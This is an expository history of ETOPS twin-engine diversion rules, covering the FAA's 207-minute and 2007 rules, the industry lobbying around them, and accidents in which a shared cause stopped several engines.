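Under a 180-minute limit, twin-engine airliners could fly between North America and Asia as long as enough airports were usable in Alaska, the Aleutian Islands and the Russian Far East. Bad weather or volcanic ash can make one of these airports unusable for the day, and the next might be slightly more than 180 minutes away. In February 1999 the Air Transport Association, which represented American airlines, asked for a 207-minute limit in the area, an increase of 15%. FAA (1999) published the request for public comment "without endorsement".

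The agency agreed to a limited version the next January. FAA's *207-Minute Extended Range Operations With Two-Engine Aircraft (ETOPS)* (2000) applied to the Boeing 777, and a policy letter in March set the conditions. Airlines could use the 207 minutes only for individual North Pacific flights when weather or airport conditions ruled out a 180-minute plan.

The FAA allowed the 207-minute limit because it could put an airplane closer to help. The preferred air traffic route passed near more airports in northern Russia and the Aleutians, even if the diversion airport named in the flight plan was up to 207 minutes away. An airport whose weather forecast is too poor for it to be named in the flight plan may still be open when a crew needs it. The FAA later refused to extend the limit to other regions because this argument depended on the geography of the North Pacific.

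### From deviation to regulation

The 207-minute limit was still a deviation from section 121.161, like every ETOPS approval since 1977. Several commenters on the request thought the FAA should write ETOPS into the regulations instead. In June 2000, the FAA asked an advisory committee of industry and public representatives to set up a working group. The FAA's *Extended Range Operations with two-Engine Aircraft* (2000) told the group to turn existing practice into rules, develop requirements for limits above 180 minutes "up to whatever extent that may be justified", and cover airplanes with any number of engines. Anyone who wanted stricter requirements for approvals up to 207 minutes had to supply data showing an unsafe condition.

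The group had more than 50 members from airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions, regulators and organizations that support families after air disasters. Its meetings were closed to the public. The FAA gave it a year, but it delivered its main report in July 2002 and the section on charter and business flights that October. The FAA published the recommendations, largely unchanged, as a proposed rule on 14 November 2003. The final rule followed on 16 January 2007 and took effect on 15 February.

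The group's risk models had shown that, at a shutdown rate of 0.01, independent engine failures need not limit the length of diversions. Regulators could therefore shift their attention from how long the second engine would last to what else on the airplane might run out.

### Fire suppression as a time limit

Cargo fire protection usually runs out first. The suppression system releases a chemical agent from containers, and once they are empty the fire can flare up again. The FAA put the historical rate of cargo and baggage fires at about one per 10 million flight hours. By the simple formula given earlier, a twin with a shutdown rate of 0.01 that always flew 330 minutes from an airport would lose both engines to independent failures about once in 900 million hours. A fire is therefore about 90 times as likely, and extra engines don't help put it out.

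The rule uses the fire-suppression time to limit which airports a dispatcher can list as alternates. For limits up to 180 minutes, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) keeps the old still-air calculation and 15-minute allowance, so a 180-minute diversion needs 195 minutes of suppression. A 207-minute diversion needs 222 minutes.

Beyond 180 minutes, the dispatcher has to account for wind and temperature but can assume that both engines are running. The working group had seen an analysis showing that the combination of an engine failure and a cargo fire at the worst point of the same flight was extremely improbable.

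Suppose a twin has 240 minutes of fire suppression, which leaves 225 after the 15-minute allowance. It cruises at 480 knots on both engines and 400 on one. The airline has approval for a 240-minute limit, and at the most remote point of the route the nearest alternate is 1,500 nautical miles away:

| Condition | Ground speed | Time to the alternate |
|---|---|---|
| One engine, still air (used for the diversion limit) | 400 knots | 225 minutes |
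| Both engines, still air | 480 knots | 188 minutes |
| Both engines, 80-knot headwind | 400 knots | 225 minutes |
| Both engines, 100-knot headwind | 380 knots | 237 minutes |

The airplane barely meets the requirement with an 80-knot headwind. If the headwind is 100 knots, the dispatcher can't list that airport, even though it is still within the airline's 240-minute limit. The airline would have to find another alternate, change the route or cancel the flight.

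The dispatcher also checks the airplane's next most time-limited system, assuming that one engine has failed. An 80-knot headwind would cut the speed on one engine to 320 knots and lengthen the diversion to 281 minutes. In its explanation of the rule, the FAA deducts 15 minutes from this system's time limit too, although the regulation is less clear. With that deduction, the system would need to last 296 minutes.

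This corrects the mismatch that Simpson and Ausrotas criticized in 1987, but only beyond 180 minutes. Under the shorter limits, a headwind matters less if both engines are working. With both engines, the same twin could reach an airport 1,200 nautical miles away in 180 minutes against an 80-knot headwind and still have its 15-minute allowance left. The same flight on one engine would take 225 minutes, half an hour longer than a 195-minute system lasts.

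### Fuel, radios and remote airports

Fuel can also set the limit, especially after a loss of cabin pressure. Twins on ETOPS flights already carried fuel for that situation. Larger airplanes had to carry enough oxygen, but no rule required them to carry enough fuel to reach an airport at low altitude.

Boeing studied a modern four-engine airplane with ordinary fuel reserves on a 16-hour flight. If it lost cabin pressure between about 7¼ and 12½ hours after takeoff, it could not reach either its origin or its destination at 10,000 feet, so the survival of the people on board would depend on finding an airport along the way. Most of the estimates the FAA cited put the rate of such pressure losses between one per million and one per 10 million flight hours. At those rates, one would happen during that window on between 1 in 190,000 and 1 in 1.9 million flights. Boeing had a commercial interest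 in showing that four engines did not make an airplane safe, but the calculation doesn't depend on engine reliability. The 2007 rule requires three- and four-engine airplanes to carry fuel for this emergency whenever they fly more than 90 minutes from an airport.

Beyond 180 minutes, the FAA also requires a satellite telephone link so that crews can call for help. Ordinary VHF radio typically reaches less than 200 miles at high altitude, and solar flares can disrupt the high-frequency radio that crews use over longer distances. During a March 2004 certification flight that simulated a failure leaving the airplane without its satellite link, solar activity cut off radio contact with air traffic control, so the test pilot abandoned the flight. Crews can send text messages, but the FAA thought typing on a small keypad in turbulence would distract them from the emergency.

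The FAA noted in 2007 that the US military had abandoned diversion airports such as Adak in the Aleutians and Wake Island in the Pacific while more flights were crossing remote regions. For diversion limits beyond 180 minutes, Code of Federal Regulations' *ETOPS Alternate Airport* (2007) therefore requires the airplane to stay within its limit of an airport with a category 7 fire service, which is meant for larger aircraft, though each alternate still needs only category 4. American airlines must also plan how to look after stranded passengers and get them out, because a diversion airport may be little more than a runway, with nowhere nearby for 300 people to sleep.

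Equipment including the fuel gauges, APU, automatic throttle and satellite link must be working before the airplane leaves. Airplane design rules in the Code of Federal Regulations also require a separate power source for some fuel pumps, in addition to the three electrical sources required for shorter limits.

### Where each limit applies

The FAA kept the limits up to 180 minutes and added a 90-minute one for Micronesia. For longer diversions, Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix P to Part 121* sets different conditions for each region:

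| Limit | Region | When an airline may use it |
|---|---|---|
| 207 minutes | North Pacific | On individual flights, if no alternate is available within 180 minutes |
| 240 minutes | North Polar Area and the area north of the North Pacific routes | On individual flights, if extreme local conditions such as severe cold or volcanic activity leave no alternate within 180 minutes |
| 240 minutes | Pacific north of the equator | On individual flights, if political or military concerns, volcanic activity, weather or airport conditions leave no alternate within 180 minutes |
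| 240 minutes | South Atlantic, Indian Ocean, and the ocean between Australia and South America or from the US West Coast to Australia, New Zealand and Polynesia | On any flight that needs it |
| Beyond 240 minutes | The same southern areas and the South Polar Area | Between named pairs of cities, after two years of ETOPS at 180 minutes or more, including one year at 240 |

The conditions are stricter in the north because there are usually airports within three hours, so an airline needs the longer limit only when some of them are unusable. Large stretches of the southern oceans have no airports that close. In both regions, the airline must already have 180-minute approval for the same airplane-engine combination, try to plan within 180 minutes, and tell the crew why it chose the longer limit.

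The polar rules apply whether or not a flight counts as ETOPS. They grew out of an FAA policy letter issued in early 2001, when airlines were planning to fly twins over the Arctic. The North Polar Area is everything north of 78° N, and the South Polar Area is everything south of 60° S. Except for flights within Alaska, an airline needs FAA approval to enter either area with any airplane, even a four-engine freighter. The airline must choose diversion airports, train its crews, make sure they can communicate, and plan for passengers stranded by a diversion. It also needs procedures to keep the fuel from freezing and to limit the crew's exposure to radiation during solar flares. The airplane normally carries at least two cold-weather suits so that crew members can work outside after landing.

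### Partial rules for three and four engines

For passenger airplanes with three or four engines, ETOPS begins at 180 minutes from an adequate airport, compared with 60 for twins. The operator must name the nearest available alternates within 240 minutes. If none are available within that time, it must name the nearest ones along the route, however far away, so these airplanes have no fixed maximum diversion time.

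The FAA exempted airplanes with more than two engines from the ETOPS maintenance program. It said that all operators would benefit from such a program, but that the extra safety did not justify the cost for airplanes with several reliable engines. It also gave operators until February 2013 to install longer-lasting fire suppression where they needed it. These airplanes needed no ETOPS type design approval if they were built within eight years of the rule taking effect. Those built later need it to fly more than 180 minutes from an airport.

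Freighters with more than two engines are exempt from nearly everything except the polar requirements. *The New FAA ETOPS Rule* (Ekstrand, Pandey and Spenser, 2007) explains that operators of these freighters argued that the costs could not be justified, and the FAA agreed. There was also a technical reason not to apply the fire-suppression limit to many freighters, because their main type of cargo compartment controls a fire without an agent that runs out. But a freighter crew can still lose cabin pressure or need a usable airport, so the exemption from the rules for those situations is based mainly on cost.

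### What an airplane can do and what an airline may do

The 2007 rule did not immediately let any twin fly further. The FAA pointed out that the new limits would require new certification of airplane-engine combinations before airlines could use them. Ekstrand and his co-authors, all from Boeing, estimated that a limit of around 330 minutes would allow the best route between any two points on earth. Regulators then approved four families of wide-body twins:

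| Airplane | Regulator and date | Longest diversion approved |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus A330 | EASA, November 2009 | 240 minutes |
| Boeing 777, certain versions | FAA, December 2011 | 330 minutes |
| Boeing 787 | FAA, May 2014 | 330 minutes |
| Airbus A350-900 | EASA, October 2014 | 370 minutes, as an option |

At 400 knots, an airliner flies 2,200 nautical miles in 330 minutes and almost 2,500 in 370. The A350 received its approval about two months before Airbus delivered the first one to an airline, and its limit was more than twice the one the FAA gave the new 777 in 1995. The 787's approval came 16 months after battery failures grounded the whole fleet.

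These are type design approvals, so they describe what the airplane can do. An American airline that buys a 777 approved for 330 minutes still can't plan a San Francisco to Tokyo flight that goes that far from an airport. It would normally plan within 180 minutes, and even if bad weather closed the usual alternates, its longest available limit on that route would be 240. To use all 330 minutes, it would need a southern route between approved cities and two years of ETOPS experience.

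### EDTO

The working group considered the name "long range operations" for flights beyond 180 minutes. Its maintenance experts objected that a second name would cause confusion and force airlines to rewrite their manuals, so the FAA kept "ETOPS" for everything. ICAO chose the name extended diversion time operations (EDTO) when it revised its international standards in 2012. Each country writes the standards into its own rules and sets the *threshold*, the flying time from an airport beyond which an airline needs EDTO approval.

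CAAF's *Extended Diversion Time Operations* (2025), the standard issued by Fiji's aviation authority, requires operators of airplanes with more than two engines to consider time-limited systems and to choose and monitor alternates along the route. It doesn't require extra maintenance or a new review of the airplane's design. That is more lenient than the American rule, which requires ETOPS type design approval for newer three- and four-engine passenger airplanes that fly beyond 180 minutes. The FAA's limits for twins have changed little since 2007. As of August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations listed only one amendment to Appendix P, from March 2018.

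## Who pushed for longer limits and who resisted?

Boeing was involved in nearly every extension of the limit from 1980 on, and it was selling long-range twins throughout. Many of its opponents also had interests at stake, such as sales of three- and four-engine airplanes. Pilots' unions worried about the safety of the people on board.

### What a twin saved

On TWA's first ETOPS flight, from Boston to Paris, the 767 burned about 10,000 pounds of fuel an hour. According to DeSantis, that was 7,000 pounds an hour less than the three-engine L-1011 that usually flew the route. Over six and a half hours, the 767 would save about 45,500 pounds of fuel, worth about $5,400 at an assumed price of 80 cents a gallon. TWA reportedly spent $2.6 million to bring each 767 up to the ETOPS standard. If the airplane replaced an L-1011 on one crossing a day, the fuel savings would cover that cost in about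 16 months.

Not all of the gains came from ETOPS. TWA could have kept the same 767 within the 60-minute limit by flying 76 nautical miles farther, which would have added about ten minutes and 1,600 pounds of fuel to the trip. Refitting the plane for longer limits made financial sense only if it let TWA use twins on more routes and on days when bad weather closed the northern airports. Later upgrades were cheaper; extending a 767's fire suppression to three hours, for example, cost about $20,000.

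Twins also let airlines fly long routes with fewer passengers. DeSantis puts the cost of a St. Louis to Paris flight at $56,000 for a 747 with 370 seats and $30,000 for a 767 with 190. The 747 was slightly cheaper per seat, at $151 against $158, but that helped only if the airline could fill enough of them. At a hypothetical average fare of $300, the 747 would need 187 passengers to cover its costs and the 767 would need 100. A 747 that was 70% full still used about 95% of its normal fuel.

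Many airlines had bought 747s for their range rather than their size, so a smaller airplane that could cross an ocean suited them. By April 1992, ETOPS flights made up a third of North Atlantic crossings.

Engine makers' interests depended on how long their engines had been in service. Pratt & Whitney and Boeing both sent the FAA data to support a 180-minute limit. But the requirement for 250,000 engine-hours favored companies with older engines, which helped General Electric win the Qantas order over Pratt & Whitney.

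### Manufacturers changed sides

McDonnell Douglas's twin-engine airliners lacked long range, and its three-engine DC-10 was already flying the ocean routes. In 1984 the company told the FAA that ETOPS was a "totally new risk" and that economic gain could never make up for the possible consequences of extending the limit too early.

Airbus's position changed along with its products:

| Period | Airbus's long-range airplanes | Its position |
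|---|---|---|
| 1983 | A300 and A310 twins | Keep ICAO's 90-minute limit for twins, or raise it to 120 |
| 1988–1991 | A310 twin; four-engine A340 in development | Worried about 180-minute diversions and opposed early ETOPS |
| 1999–2004 | A330 twin and four-engine A340 | Opposed the 207-minute limit and the FAA's 2003 proposal |
| 2008 | A330 and A340; A350 twin in development | Complained that Europe's draft ETOPS guidance was outdated |
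| 2009–2014 | A330 and A350 twins | Won approval for 240 and then 370 minutes |

DeSantis thinks Airbus fought early ETOPS to protect sales of the A340. Airlines advertised the extra engines, and Virgin Atlantic painted "4 Engines 4 Longhaul" on its A340s. But Airbus also sold twins, and in 1988 an industry journal reported that the company feared "one or two dramas" on long diversions would turn the public against ETOPS altogether. According to DeSantis, Airbus joined Boeing in 1996 in asking regulators to go beyond 180 minutes, so its opposition in 1999 may have been partly to how the FAA was extending the limit.

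### The case against flying on one engine

The British Air Line Pilots Association argued in 1983 that longer limits for twins would be "tantamount to permitting single-engine passenger flights over water". That is accurate once one engine has stopped, but wrong for flights as a whole. At the 180-minute shutdown rate, a single-engine airplane would lose all thrust on about one eight-hour flight in 6,250, while a twin would lose both engines to unrelated causes on about one in 52 million.

 

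Sprogis (1990), in *Continuing the Etops Debate A Philosophy of Safety Overview*, quotes a safety analysis by Robert Besco, who called ETOPS "troublesome" because "the failure of only one system on an aircraft" should not force it to operate under emergency conditions. A four-engine airplane that loses one engine still has three, while a twin has no spare left. Its crew then needs everything else to go right, including the weather, which engine reliability does not affect. Sprogis describes a twin that diverted on one engine to an airport where conditions had fallen below safe landing limits by the time it arrived.

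Sprogis also asked why manufacturers hadn't put the new engines on three- and four-engine airplanes, which would then have had both better engines and more of them. His question is hard to answer on safety grounds alone. The main reason was cost, since extra engines add fuel, drag and maintenance. The safety benefit would also have been small if engine failures were independent. A rate of one double failure in 52 million flights is less than 1% of the fatal accident rate from all causes given in EASA's guidance. If one cause can stop several engines, the benefit of a third or fourth is harder to estimate.

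Supporters replied that engines cause only a minority of diversions. The FAA cited Boeing data in which engine shutdowns accounted for less than 10% of diversions by Boeing's ETOPS twins. Defense Daily, citing the industry group's report, put the share at one in four, probably because that figure included engine problems that didn't end in a shutdown. The FAA added that, counting all causes, three- and four-engine airplanes diverted more often than ETOPS twins.

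After United's Flight 842, a veteran pilot said he would rather be in a 777 on one engine, 1,100 nautical miles from an airport, than in a four-engine DC-8 at the same distance with a cargo fire and no extinguishers. Crews had flown DC-8s to Hawaii without extinguishers for years. But he gave the four-engine airplane both the worse emergency and the worse equipment, so his comparison is a good argument for putting fire suppression on every long-range airplane but little evidence about how many engines they should have.

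The variety of causes doesn't support longer limits either. Defense Daily noted that crews often have only tens of minutes between the first smoke and the loss of the airplane. Whatever engines the airplane has, a crew with an uncontrolled fire is worse off the further it is from an airport.

### The fight over 27 minutes

By 1999 the pilots' unions had split. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) co-signed the airlines' request for a 207-minute limit in the North Pacific, although ALPA says it was skeptical at first. Doyle reported that the Allied Pilots Association, which represents American Airlines' pilots, opposed the request even though American was one of the airlines behind it.

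The airlines wanted an extension because, when winter weather shut some airports, parts of the route could lie 4 to 13 minutes beyond the 180-minute limit, according to Flight International. In good weather, the extension could also cut up to half an hour from a flight between San Francisco and Tokyo.

Airlines, unions and Boeing worked on the draft policy with FAA representatives. The text in FAA's *207-Minute Extended Range Operations With Two-Engine Aircraft (ETOPS) Operation Approval Criteria* (1999) reads as if the agency had already agreed, since it includes the words "It has been determined by the FAA that a need exists".

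Boeing supplied a reliability study. Its twin-engine jets had made nearly 1.4 million ETOPS flights without a 180-minute diversion, and the company said no jetliner of any kind had ever made one. Boeing concluded that the new limit was unlikely to lead to such a diversion and that a formal review of the 777's certification data was "probably unnecessary", though it did an analysis. Four years later, Flight 842 flew for about three hours on one engine.

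Of the 44 comments the FAA received, 12 opposed the extension. The Allied Pilots Association argued that airlines could serve every market except South America to New Zealand under the existing limit, and that wanting to save money was not the same as needing a change. It suspected the real purpose was to help Boeing sell the 777 as a replacement for older three- and four-engine airplanes. The FAA rejected any link between its decision and airplane sales.

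The two sides also disagreed about how often airlines would use the extra time. The union said Boeing and the airlines had themselves spoken of using it only a few days a year. United's dispatchers studied more than a year of weather and estimated that 10% to 15% of departures would use it, mostly night flights from Japan. They also found that airports ruled out by a poor forecast had stayed open for landing. United stood to gain from the extension, but this was the best evidence anyone offered that a 207-minute plan could keep an airplane closer to usable airports.

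Opponents feared that a longer limit would give governments and companies a reason to close remote airports that any airplane might need. Boeing was helping to pay for the airport on Midway Island, according to AVweb's *ETOPS Mania*, and denied that it would use the longer limit to justify closing that airport. The FAA answered that about 90% of flights would still plan within 180 minutes and so would need the same airports.

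Airbus's Paul Clark told Doyle, "We don't like ETOPS by stealth". He wanted a full public debate before any limit went beyond 180 minutes. Airbus denied that its position had anything to do with selling A340s. The FAA accepted much of Airbus's argument. It agreed that the airlines' draft might be too broad, and it restricted where and when they could use the extra time. Those restrictions ruled out most of the half-hour savings in good weather. The agency also took comments for another 45 days, which Aviation Week's *FAA Approves 207-Minute ETOPS On North Pacific* attributes to opposition from Airbus and the Allied Pilots Association. The FAA later told its rulemaking group to consider the comments from both rounds.

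### Operators who had never had these rules

The FAA's 2003 proposal drew new opponents because it would apply ETOPS requirements to three- and four-engine airplanes. Most of the more than 50 commenters supported the general framework, but operators and manufacturers of these airplanes said that the rules were too expensive and that 35 years of safe flying showed they were unnecessary.

They also caught a mistake in the FAA's economic analysis. The agency had counted access to new routes as a benefit, but these airplanes had never been restricted from flying those routes. The FAA acknowledged the error in 2007.

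It didn't accept the argument from experience, because most of those 35 years of flights had stayed reasonably close to good airports, and their good record was weak evidence about flights far from them. Flights over remote areas were also becoming more common. Transport Canada counted 85,000 flights over the Canadian Arctic in 1999 and 142,000 in 2004, and the industry expected 39,000 flights a year on the polar routes by 2010.

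Cost objections changed the final rule the most. They are the main reason for its maintenance and freighter exemptions and its later deadlines for larger airplanes. The FAA estimated that the whole rule would cost $20.9 million over 16 years, about as much as TWA would have paid to refit eight 767s.

Opponents of longer limits for twins got much less of what they wanted. Learmount reported that Airbus, British pilots, a group representing crash victims' families, and Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities had criticized the proposal. The European regulators found many of the FAA's claims about twins imprecise. The final rule still let twins fly beyond 180 minutes.

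In Europe, EASA made the opposite choice and left three- and four-engine airplanes out of its new guidance. In EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2008-01* (2010), Rolls-Royce attributed this to operators' concerns. EASA said its impact assessment had not fully demonstrated a need for the rules, and that diversion statistics for European airplanes supported this. The Association of European Airlines was "very satisfied". The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, asked EASA to cover diversions by three- and four-engine airplanes too, but EASA refused.

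### How far money decided the outcome

Commercial pressure largely determined when the FAA reconsidered the limit. Manufacturers or airlines asked for each major extension, and in 1988 *Aviation Week* described the agency as under "strong pressure" from companies that wanted bigger markets. Industry also helped write the proposals, sometimes in private.

Boeing had less control over the conditions. DeSantis points out that the FAA could have exempted twins in the 1980s, much as it had exempted three-engine jets in 1964, or adopted ICAO's looser limit. Instead, Boeing waited five years for 120-minute approval and had to add backup systems. Published criteria also made it harder to favor one company. Airbus's A310 qualified under the same circular as Boeing's 757, and the 207-minute policy excluded Boeing's own 767, which lacked the required backup power for its fuel pumps.

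Shared fleet data also helped. The FAA counted engine shutdowns across the world fleet, so a manufacturer couldn't base its case on its best customers' records. The FAA could also use one company's record to test another's argument, as when it cited the Airbus A320 in support of the early ETOPS that Airbus opposed.

Boeing's rivals had the money, expertise, and motive to examine its claims, but they were useful critics only while they had different airplanes to sell. Their objections in 1999 led to a narrower policy and helped bring about a public rulemaking.

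### What became of the larger airplanes

McDonnell Douglas sold only 200 of its three-engine MD-11s. The airplane missed its promised weight, range and fuel consumption, and it had to compete with both the A340 and the 747-400. The company merged with Boeing in 1997.

Airbus's A330 and A340 offer a clearer comparison, because they were essentially the same airplane with two engines or four. Airbus stopped making the A340 in 2011 after selling 377. By 2013, Airbus had sold more than 1,000 A330s, and Boeing had sold more than 1,300 777s. Four engines were already expensive, and longer limits removed the main reason for airlines to pay for them.

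The largest four-engine airliners stayed in production somewhat longer. Airbus delivered its last A380 in 2021, and Boeing delivered its last 747, a freighter, in early 2023. Both companies now build only twin-engine airliners, so neither has a commercial reason to argue against longer limits.

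## What has made both engines stop?

No ETOPS aircraft is known to have crashed because its two engines failed for unrelated reasons. When airliners have lost power from every engine, the failures have usually had a single cause, such as a mistake that mechanics repeated on each engine or a problem with the fuel. Regulators can learn little about these shared causes from the shutdown rate.

### Forty years of ETOPS flying

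In 1985 airlines made fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month. By 2004 they made more than 1,000 a day, according to the FAA, which is at least a thirtyfold increase. Defense Daily, using Boeing's figures, counted 92 airlines flying them. The Boeing 767 fleet passed one million ETOPS flights in April 1998, and by 2007 the 777 was the only other twin to have done so, Boeing said.

Recent totals are harder to establish because twins are now the normal way to cross an ocean. According to ICAO's *EDTO Foundation* (2019), a set of training slides, most flights across the Atlantic and Pacific are ETOPS flights. Only about ten airlines had approval to go beyond 180 minutes at the time. In 2025 Boeing reported that 787s alone were making 2,100 flights a day, averaging about six hours each. Some of those flights stay near airports the whole way, but if half are ETOPS flights, the 787 now makes about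 as many ETOPS flights as all twins did in 2004.

Engines became more reliable over the same period. The FAA says that before ETOPS it thought 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours was the best rate the industry could achieve, and that rates have since fallen to 0.01 or lower. *ETOPS & EDTO Part 1* (Fortunato, 2025), a presentation by an Airbus specialist, also gives a typical rate of about 0.01.

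With engines this reliable, it is not surprising that two unrelated failures haven't caused a crash. At 1,000 flights a day, the earlier calculation gave one such double failure about every 140 years, or about 0.28 in 40 years, even with a shutdown rate of 0.02 and an airport always three hours away. There would probably have been no such crash even if the engines had been somewhat worse.

### Did ETOPS make engines better?

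The FAA gives ETOPS much of the credit for the improvement. It argues that manufacturers had to keep the world-fleet shutdown rate below a maximum, so they redesigned parts and pushed airlines to maintain engines better. It adds that three- and four-engine airplanes benefited too, because many of them use the same engines or closely related ones.

The timing fits, but jet engines had been improving for decades before 1985. Intervals between overhauls grew longer in the 1960s without an ETOPS program to encourage it. Shutdowns were also so expensive that airlines had good reason to prevent them on any route.

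A good test would compare engines that had to meet ETOPS standards with engines that didn't. Fortunato comes close to this while arguing that a jet engine's size doesn't affect its failure rate. He puts the typical rate at about 0.01 for engines ranging from the JT8D to the Trent XWB. The JT8D dates from the early 1960s and mostly powered short-haul airliners, while Rolls-Royce designed the Trent XWB for the long-range A350. If an engine that spent most of its life near airports ended up about as reliable as one built for ETOPS, ETOPS can't be the whole explanation.

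This is weak evidence, however. The JT8D also powered the 737-200, which the FAA approved for ETOPS in 1985, so ETOPS may have helped that engine too. The FAA's own claim has the same problem, because if the benefits spread to every airplane, no unaffected engines are left for comparison.

The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret. Manufacturers reached half the 0.02 rate allowed by the 180-minute standard, even though after 1990 the FAA could no longer routinely add repairs to the CMP document. This suggests they had motives beyond meeting the standard, but they might well have wanted a wide margin because their customers could lose routes if the rate exceeded the limit.

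ETOPS probably sped up the improvement. It made engineers trace the cause of each shutdown and airlines watch oil consumption and engine temperatures closely. Both practices should have caught faults that would otherwise have stopped engines. We don't know how much of the fall from 0.02 to 0.01 ETOPS accounts for.

### Why one shared cause outweighs two unrelated ones

Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* when one cause stops two or more engines. In a *cascading failure*, the first failure, or the crew's response to it, leads to the next. Neither fits the assumption that engines fail independently of each other.

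If one in every 1,000 engine shutdowns had a cause that also stopped the other engine, shared causes would be about 17 times as likely as two unrelated failures to stop both engines on the eight-hour flight from the earlier example. The table extends this comparison to more reliable engines and a longer diversion limit.

| Shutdown rate and diversion limit | Both engines stop for unrelated reasons, per 100 million flights | Both stop from a shared cause, per 100 million flights | Shared cause compared with unrelated |
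|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 180 minutes | 1.9 | 32 | 17 times |
| 0.01, 180 minutes | 0.48 | 16 | 33 times |
| 0.01, 330 minutes | 0.88 | 16 | 18 times |

Shared causes matter more as engines improve, because halving the shutdown rate cuts unrelated double failures to a quarter but shared-cause ones only to a half. If *c* is the fraction of shutdowns that also stop the other engine, *t* is the diversion time in hours and *r* is the shutdown rate per engine-hour, the ratio of shared-cause to unrelated double failures is *c* ÷ (*t* × *r*). The length of the flight cancels out. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours and a diversion time of 180 minutes, the two risks are equal when about one shutdown in 17,000 has a shared cause.

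The one in 1,000 figure is only an illustration, and the fraction could change as engines improve. Better bearings, for example, could halve the shutdown rate without reducing failures from contaminated fuel. Shared failures would then stay at 32 per 100 million flights, which is one in 500 of the remaining shutdowns and 67 times the risk from unrelated failures.

As the last row of the table shows, raising the diversion limit from 180 to 330 minutes increases the combined risk only from about 16.5 to 16.9 per 100 million flights. If both engines on a flight stop at once, the crew can only glide, which from cruising height takes them roughly 100 nautical miles. The old 60-minute rule allowed twins to fly 400 nautical miles from an airport, so even that rule wouldn't have saved most of these flights.

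Distance still matters if the engines stop at different times. A crew with 40 minutes between the first sign of trouble and the last engine stopping may reach a runway 40 minutes away.

### The same mistake on three engines

On 5 May 1983 a three-engine Eastern Air Lines L-1011 left Miami for Nassau. Overnight, mechanics had replaced the chip detectors on all three engines, which are magnetic plugs that collect metal particles from the oil. The new detectors lacked the rubber O-rings needed to seal them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the mechanics were used to getting detectors with the O-rings already attached. They turned the engines over afterwards to check for leaks, but not for long enough to see any.

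Near Nassau, the crew shut down the middle engine because its oil pressure was low, and turned back to Miami. Then the oil readings for the other two engines fell. The crew suspected the gauges, because it seemed so unlikely that all three engines would run out of oil together. It would have been, if the causes had been unrelated. Both remaining engines stopped within minutes of each other, and the airplane descended without power from about 13,000 feet to 4,000 before the crew restarted the middle engine. They landed in Miami on that engine alone.

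The NTSB criticized Eastern's managers for not responding properly to earlier incidents of the same kind. Each was a warning that mechanics could make the same mistake on any engine they worked on, but an airline that counted each incident only as a single engine shutdown would have missed this.

ICAO argues in its slides that a maintenance error is worse on a twin, because a mechanic who makes the same mistake on two engines affects both of a twin's engines but only two of the four on a larger airplane. That is right if the job is done on only two engines. Eastern's mechanics did the same job on all three engines, so the third engine didn't help.

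### Too little fuel

Two months later, on 23 July 1983, an Air Canada 767 ran out of fuel at 41,000 feet on a flight from Montreal to Edmonton by way of Ottawa. The fuel gauges weren't working, so the ground crew measured the depth of the fuel with a stick and worked out its weight. The 767 used kilograms, but most of the airline's other airplanes used pounds. The flight needed 22,300 kilograms of fuel. To convert liters to kilograms, the crew should have multiplied by about 0.8, but they multiplied by 1.77, the weight of a liter of fuel in pounds. The airplane left with about 22,300 pounds, less than half of what it needed.

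In Ottawa, the crew had the tanks measured again, but the second check used the same conversion factor and again indicated enough fuel. When the engines stopped over Manitoba, the pilots glided to a disused air force base at Gimli, and everyone survived. This wasn't an ETOPS flight, since the first ETOPS passenger service was still 18 months away.

On 24 August 2001, Air Transat Flight 236, an ETOPS flight using an Airbus A330, left Toronto for Lisbon with more fuel than the rules required. Portuguese investigators found that mechanics had recently installed a replacement right engine with a hydraulic pipe that didn't match the fuel pipe next to it. The pipes rubbed together until the fuel pipe cracked over the Atlantic.

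The crew first saw strange oil readings and then noticed that the right tanks held less fuel than the left. They treated this as an ordinary imbalance and opened the *crossfeed*, which sent fuel from the left side to the leak. The crossfeed is a valve that lets either side's fuel reach both engines. The procedure warned against opening it if there might be a leak, but the crew worked from memory and for some time suspected a computer error.

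The right engine stopped first and the left one 13 minutes later, about 65 nautical miles from the Azores. The airplane glided for about 19 minutes and landed at Lajes, and all 306 people on board survived. Only one engine had the cracked pipe. Both engines failed because the crew connected the two fuel supplies, which made this a cascading failure.

The captain had turned toward the Azores before either engine stopped, and the ETOPS rules had ensured that there was an airport to divert to. But it was only by luck that the airplane was within gliding distance of it when the second engine stopped. If the leak had started earlier or been faster, the same mistake could have left the airplane over open ocean, too far away to glide to the airport.

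In its 2007 rule, the FAA describes these two flights without naming them and says the people on board were "extremely lucky". In response, it required an alert that warns the crew when there is too little fuel to reach the destination but still enough to divert. The FAA said that this "will prevent low fuel quantity problems from becoming accidents on ETOPS flights". But the rule exempts existing types of twins approved only for 180 minutes or less, so the 767 and the A330, both existing types, could still qualify for 180 minutes without the alert.

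The alert also depends on an accurate figure for the fuel on board. On the Air Canada flight, the gauges were not working and the crew had typed the wrong quantity into the flight computer. A warning calculated from that quantity would have come too late.

Crews can also cause a cascading failure by shutting down the wrong engine. In January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland 737, and the pilots shut down the right one. The damaged engine failed as they approached East Midlands Airport, and 47 people died. A crew under stress must identify the failed engine correctly on any airplane, but on a twin a mistake leaves no good engine running.

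### Ice, polymer and biocide

British Airways Flight 38, a 777 from Beijing, lost power from both engines on 17 January 2008, about two miles from the runway at Heathrow. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) concluded that ice had probably formed from the small amount of water always present in jet fuel and built up inside the fuel pipes during the long, cold flight. When fuel flow increased during the approach, it carried the ice into the heat exchangers, where hot engine oil warms the fuel as it passes through a bundle of small tubes. The ice blocked the ends of the tubes. The right engine lost power first, and the left followed seven seconds later. The airplane landed short of the runway, but nobody died.

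The two engines had separate fuel systems, as intended. But the systems had the same design and contained the same fuel, which had been equally cold for equally long, and both engines needed more of it at the same moment. Separate systems protect against a fault in one of them, but much less against conditions that affect both. The AAIB noted that the certification rules had not covered this kind of ice release, because nobody had recognized the danger.

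Two engines in the same conditions don't always both fail. That November, a Delta 777 was cruising over Montana when one engine lost power in the same way, but the other kept running. Rolls-Royce redesigned the heat exchanger to make ice less likely to block it.

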